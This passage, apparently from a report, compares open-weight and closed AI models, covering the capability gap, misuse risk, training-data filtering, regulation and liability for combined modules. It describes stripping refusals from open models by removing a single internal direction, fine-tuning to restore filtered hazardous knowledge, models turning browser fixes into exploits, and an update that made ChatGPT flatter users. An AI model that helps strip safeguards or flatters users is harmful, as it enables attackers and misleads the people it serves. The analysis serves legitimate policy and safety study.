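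Outsiders do contribute to published monolithic models. Kliukovkin examined thousands of public adapters for just seven models. Goddard and colleagues, who developed the merging tool MergeKit, reported in 2024 that people had merged thousands of models and that some of the merged models ranked among the best on a public leaderboard for open models. The ranking is limited evidence of their quality, because some models on the leaderboard had probably been trained on its test questions.

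Most of these contributions are new variants of a model rather than improvements to a shared one. In an open-source project, a maintainer can read a ten-line change and accept it, which improves the software for every user. An adapter may contain tens of millions of numbers, and a maintainer can evaluate them only by testing their effects. Accepting a second adapter may also undo part of the first, as seen in task vector arithmetic.

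Users also have to retrain their adapters when the developer trains a new model from scratch, because an adapter depends on the particular weights it was trained with rather than on a stable interface. An Apache extension, by contrast, keeps working as long as the interface stays the same, even if programmers rewrite the code behind it.

Outsiders can therefore adapt a published monolithic model, but they can't improve it together as they can with modular software. A modular model might make that possible. FlexOlmo comes closest to Apache's design, since its frozen public model gives contributors a stable base to build on. However, no outside data owners took part in its tests, so the results don't show that independent organizations would contribute or that their experts would work well together. Wang and colleagues released both EMO and the ordinary model they compared it with, so others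 can test EMO's groups of experts. They have not reported any modules from outside contributors.

Open weights also help people who build a harness around a model without editing its weights, because they can keep the exact version they downloaded for as long as they like. A company can change or withdraw a model it offers only as a service.

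## Capability, misuse and responsibility in open and closed development

People who want to do harm can download open weights too. How much this matters depends on what the downloadable models can do.

### How far open-weight models trail

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. The testing company Artificial Analysis scores older and newer models on one scale, its Progress Index. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score.

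On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, an upgrade of Kimi K3, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323 points and was 177 days behind.

Such a lag grows by one day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. The figure also doesn't predict how long open models will need to reach 368.

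Other groups have used different tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index and averages the lag over every day of a period. *How far behind are open models?* separates benchmarks with public questions from those with private ones. Two further estimates cover only hacking. They come from *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

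| Source | What it measures | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Progress Index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Index of many benchmarks | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

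Part of the spread comes from how each source treats near-ties. Epoch AI counts an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed one is significantly better. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. These scores are uncertain by several points, so the two models may count as level. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

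The gap on private benchmarks is probably larger because developers of open models tune them more heavily to public tests. These comparisons also leave out unreleased closed models.

The gap between open and closed models can change faster when measured in points than in months. According to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Kimi scored 55 in October on the Intelligence Index, another measure by Artificial Analysis, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. By early December it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had both released new models in between. Artificial Analysis also changes the tests in this index from version to version, which may account for some of the difference.

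### Why the strongest open models are Chinese, and who pays for them

Kimi's closest open rivals come from DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.ai, which are also Chinese companies. The leading American companies earn money by selling access to their best models, and any hosting firm could undercut them if they published the weights. Meta used to publish its Llama models, but Epoch AI lists its April 2026 model, Muse Spark, as available only through a service.

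Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because it had too little computing capacity. US export controls make it difficult for Moonshot to buy more chips, but the model can still spread if other companies host it. Foreign customers who would not send their data to a Chinese company can also run the weights themselves.

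Open developers still need revenue. Moonshot sells access to its own hosted version at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Its licence for Kimi K2, quoted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026), required very large commercial products to display the model's name. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes the licence for K3 as restrictive. Amazon can profit by renting out the computers on which customers can run Ergo. Public money or donations pay for models such as Apertus and Olmo.

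Some of the cost may fall on closed developers. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. Forkast reports that Michael Kratsios, a White House official, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable. If open models depend heavily on distillation, they can follow closed models closely but will have trouble overtaking them.

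Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that the long-term outcome for open models will depend more on economics than on capability. Companies increasingly use open models for repetitive tasks, where price matters most, and income from this work could fund better open models.

### What changes once the weights are public

A company that hosts its model can see how people use it and cut off those who misuse it. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations. Anthropic's safeguards had failed to prevent the attacks, a few of which succeeded, but the company noticed the activity, closed the accounts and warned the victims.

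A developer can't do this with downloaded weights. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) notes that once the files have spread, the developer is less able to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards. Users can also remove the safeguards. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that refusals in 13 open chat models depended largely on a single direction in the hidden state. When they removed this direction from the weights, the models mostly stopped refusing and kept nearly all their other abilities. Users didn't need to do this to hack with Kimi K3 because, according to The Decoder, its safeguards didn't block work on exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw.

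An open release also cannot be undone. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a hosted model can switch the model off, but after an open release only the potential victims can respond, by improving their defences. Tests before an open release therefore have to find every serious danger, including abilities that appear only when someone later gives the model better tools.

The size of the largest models limits who can run them. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so just storing them in memory requires 20 chips with 80 gigabytes each. At $2 per chip per hour, that costs $40 an hour. That is too expensive for casual misuse but not for an organized criminal group, which could also look for a hosting firm that doesn't monitor its customers.

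### The marginal-risk test

Publishing an open model doesn't necessarily make the world more dangerous, even if someone could misuse it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) proposes judging a release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with closed models and older technology, such as search engines.

An assessment of misuse risk starts with a specific threat, then establishes how serious that threat is without open models and which defences already exist. It then needs evidence that open models make the threat worse, an estimate of how easily defenders could adapt, and a statement of its assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies of misuse skipped some of these steps. The evidence of added risk was strongest for sexual images made without the subject's consent.

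When programmers fix a security flaw in the browser Firefox, the fix can become public before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Skilled people could already do this, so the model adds risk by lowering the cost and increasing the number of possible attackers. Browser makers can reduce that risk by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

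How much Kimi K3.1 Pro added to attackers' capabilities depends on the test. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, Kimi solved 81% of the tasks, while DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). By this measure, Kimi added little to what attackers could already download. But in AISI's tests of longer attacks on simulated networks, Kimi was the first open-weight model to match Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June. Neither model completed the hardest network.

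Moonshot says it aims to avoid open releases that would surpass the hacking ability of all existing models, including closed ones. This is a weaker standard than marginal risk. Anthropic gives Mythos only to approved organizations, so most criminals can't use it. An open model of equal ability would meet Moonshot's standard but still give those criminals an ability they didn't have before.

A test that compares each release only with the latest rival can also miss a rise in total risk, because many developers could each publish a model slightly better than the last and every release would pass. Capabilities can grow quickly. For example, Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of Moonshot's tasks in July, and its successor solved 81% in October. Regulators could catch the cumulative increase by also comparing new models with those available on a fixed earlier date.

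### Leaving hazardous material out of training

Users can remove refusals from open-weight models, so a more durable safeguard is to train the model without the hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data that left out documents about biological threats. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents and a classifier checked them. This filtering added less than 1% to the training computation.

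Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of hazardous biology, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models also withstood fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training withstood.

That is a strong result compared with other safeguards, but by the rule of thumb used earlier for Olmo 3, the attack takes only about $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ operations, or $17 of computing. Collecting the text would be harder for most attackers. Roland and colleagues expect filtered models to recover part of the missing knowledge if someone trains them with much more data or computing power. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models can still use hazardous information in the prompt, so filtering gives little protection when the model can search the web.

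Moonshot filtered training material to limit its model's hacking ability. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced this ability to security-related text in a late stage of pretraining and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept general programming. In Moonshot's test of this ability, the model receives a program's source code and a short hint, and has up to three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice.

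| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

The 90.5% belongs to a comparison version that Moonshot did not publish. The hacking ability that anyone can download therefore rose from 33.3% to 81%. Without the removal, it would have risen by 57.2 points, so the removal prevented about a sixth of the increase. If all tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the removal would raise the number of attempts an attacker needs per exploit from about 1.8 to about 2.4.

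The comparison is still useful because it isolates the effect of the data and few developers publish anything like it. But Moonshot's figures don't show whether an attacker could restore the lost ability by fine-tuning the model on security tasks.

The two results differ partly because of the subject. Much of the hazard in biology comes from specific facts, which a filter can remove. But writing an exploit requires an understanding of ordinary programs, which a useful programming model must have. Another difference is that Moonshot filtered only the later stages of training, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered every stage. Nobody has shown that their method works equally well in a model as large as Kimi, which might infer some of the missing facts from related material.

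### The case against closed development

If the most capable models stay closed, a few companies decide what these models do, who can use them and at what price. Interconnects counts only four substantial providers of closed models. This concentration also makes it easier for governments to control the models. When US export controls took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market, customers who had built products on them had to wait or switch to other models, regardless of their own conduct.

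Customers of a hosted model can't refuse changes. In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, and users had no way to stay on the previous version. With open weights, they could have kept it, and researchers could have compared the two versions to find out what had changed.

Closed developers can answer that central control also makes repairs faster. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, which corrected the fault for everyone, while a faulty open model stays in use wherever people don't replace it. Closed developers can also point out that they now let outside evaluators examine their models, although the companies set the terms.

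Critics of open-weight models best answer the concern about concentration of power by arguing that publishing weights doesn't distribute the chips needed to run or train large models, so a country without data centers still depends on someone else's. It is also unclear who would pay for new models if every hosting firm could copy them for free. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism."

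These replies are weakest on dependence on a provider, because a customer who needs a stable product gains little from the provider's ability to change it quickly. Such customers can already use open models for any task that closed models could do about a year ago, unless they cannot afford the hardware or a hosting firm. Customers who need the newest abilities still have to use closed models.

### How current rules treat open models

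The EU's AI Act exempts developers of general-purpose models with public weights and a free and open-source licence from preparing technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under European Commission guidelines, a licence with special restrictions for products above a certain number of users doesn't count as free and open-source.

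This relief ends when a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The main training run of the larger Olmo 3 model took about a ninth of that. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so it would cross the line after

$$\frac{10^{25}}{6 \times 104 \times 10^{9}} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{13}$$

or 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot trained the smaller Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion, so K3 has very probably crossed it. Its developer would then have to assess and reduce serious risks just as a closed developer must, but with fewer means of doing so after release.

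China's draft export controls of October 2026 would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities, according to AsiaOne. A second AsiaOne article, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), reports that technology already public through open-source releases would be exempt and that other open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The draft could still affect whether companies may publish later models with stronger hacking abilities.

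US state laws on frontier developers depend on the size of the developer and its models, not on whether the weights are public. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and places its main duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028.

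Requirements to report incidents work less well for open-weight models, because a developer may never learn of an incident on someone else's computer. A state would also have trouble enforcing its law against a foreign company whose model weights are already on thousands of machines.

### An open base with restricted modules

A developer could take a middle course between open and closed release by publishing only the core of a GRAM model, as Roland and colleagues suggest, and running the complete model for approved users.

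There is still little evidence that this would withstand attack, and anyone who downloads the core has unlimited time to try to restore a removed capability. Roland and colleagues tested whether the capability came back by fine-tuning their larger models on about half a million tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues used up to 600 times as many.

The restricted modules also need strict protection. The virology module of Roland and colleagues' 800-million-parameter model would fit into a file of about 100 megabytes. If an approved laboratory leaked this file, anyone could attach it to the public core. The developer would do better to keep the modules on its own servers, but researchers would then depend on the developer again.

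As another compromise, a company could offer a model only as a service at first, then publish the weights some months later if no serious misuse has come to light. Defenders could use the model in the meantime to fix vulnerabilities. AISI similarly describes the existing gap between closed and open models as advance notice of abilities that will soon be available without a provider's protections. A fixed delay would make that notice more predictable, but only if competitors observed it too.

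### Who is responsible when modules fail together

Suppose a clinic's supplier combines an open base model from one company with an adapter from another. The supplier updates both in the same week, and the share of dangerous answers rises. To find the cause, it tests all four combinations:

| | Old adapter | New adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Old base model | 1% | 1% |
| New base model | 1% | 9% |

Restoring either old module removes the fault, so this test can't show which one is to blame. Each maker can truthfully say that its new version worked with the other's old one. Such faults are plausible because an adapter can weaken a model's safety training, and its effect depends on the weights it modifies.

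European law places most of the responsibility on whoever assembles the system. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on the provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. An adapter trained on 10 million tokens for the larger Olmo 3 model would use less than a hundred-thousandth of that threshold. For high-risk systems, the AI Act treats a company as the provider if it puts its name on the system or changes it substantially. Commercial suppliers of components must give that company the information it needs, but most makers of free and open-source components are exempt.

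The EU's new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured patient can claim full compensation from the manufacturer or from the maker of a defective component. Software that volunteers publish outside commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a product is liable for that product. In the example, neither module is clearly defective by itself, so the patient's simplest claim is against the supplier.

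This is a reasonable default because only the supplier could have tested the combination before patients used it. However, it can test the combination properly only if it controls when each module changes. With open weights, it can keep the old base model until the tests are complete. If the base model is a hosted service whose provider replaces it without notice, the supplier may be liable for a combination it never chose. Its contract with the provider would need to guarantee fixed versions and advance warning of changes, and the supplier would have to keep records of what passed between the modules to show where the fault arose.
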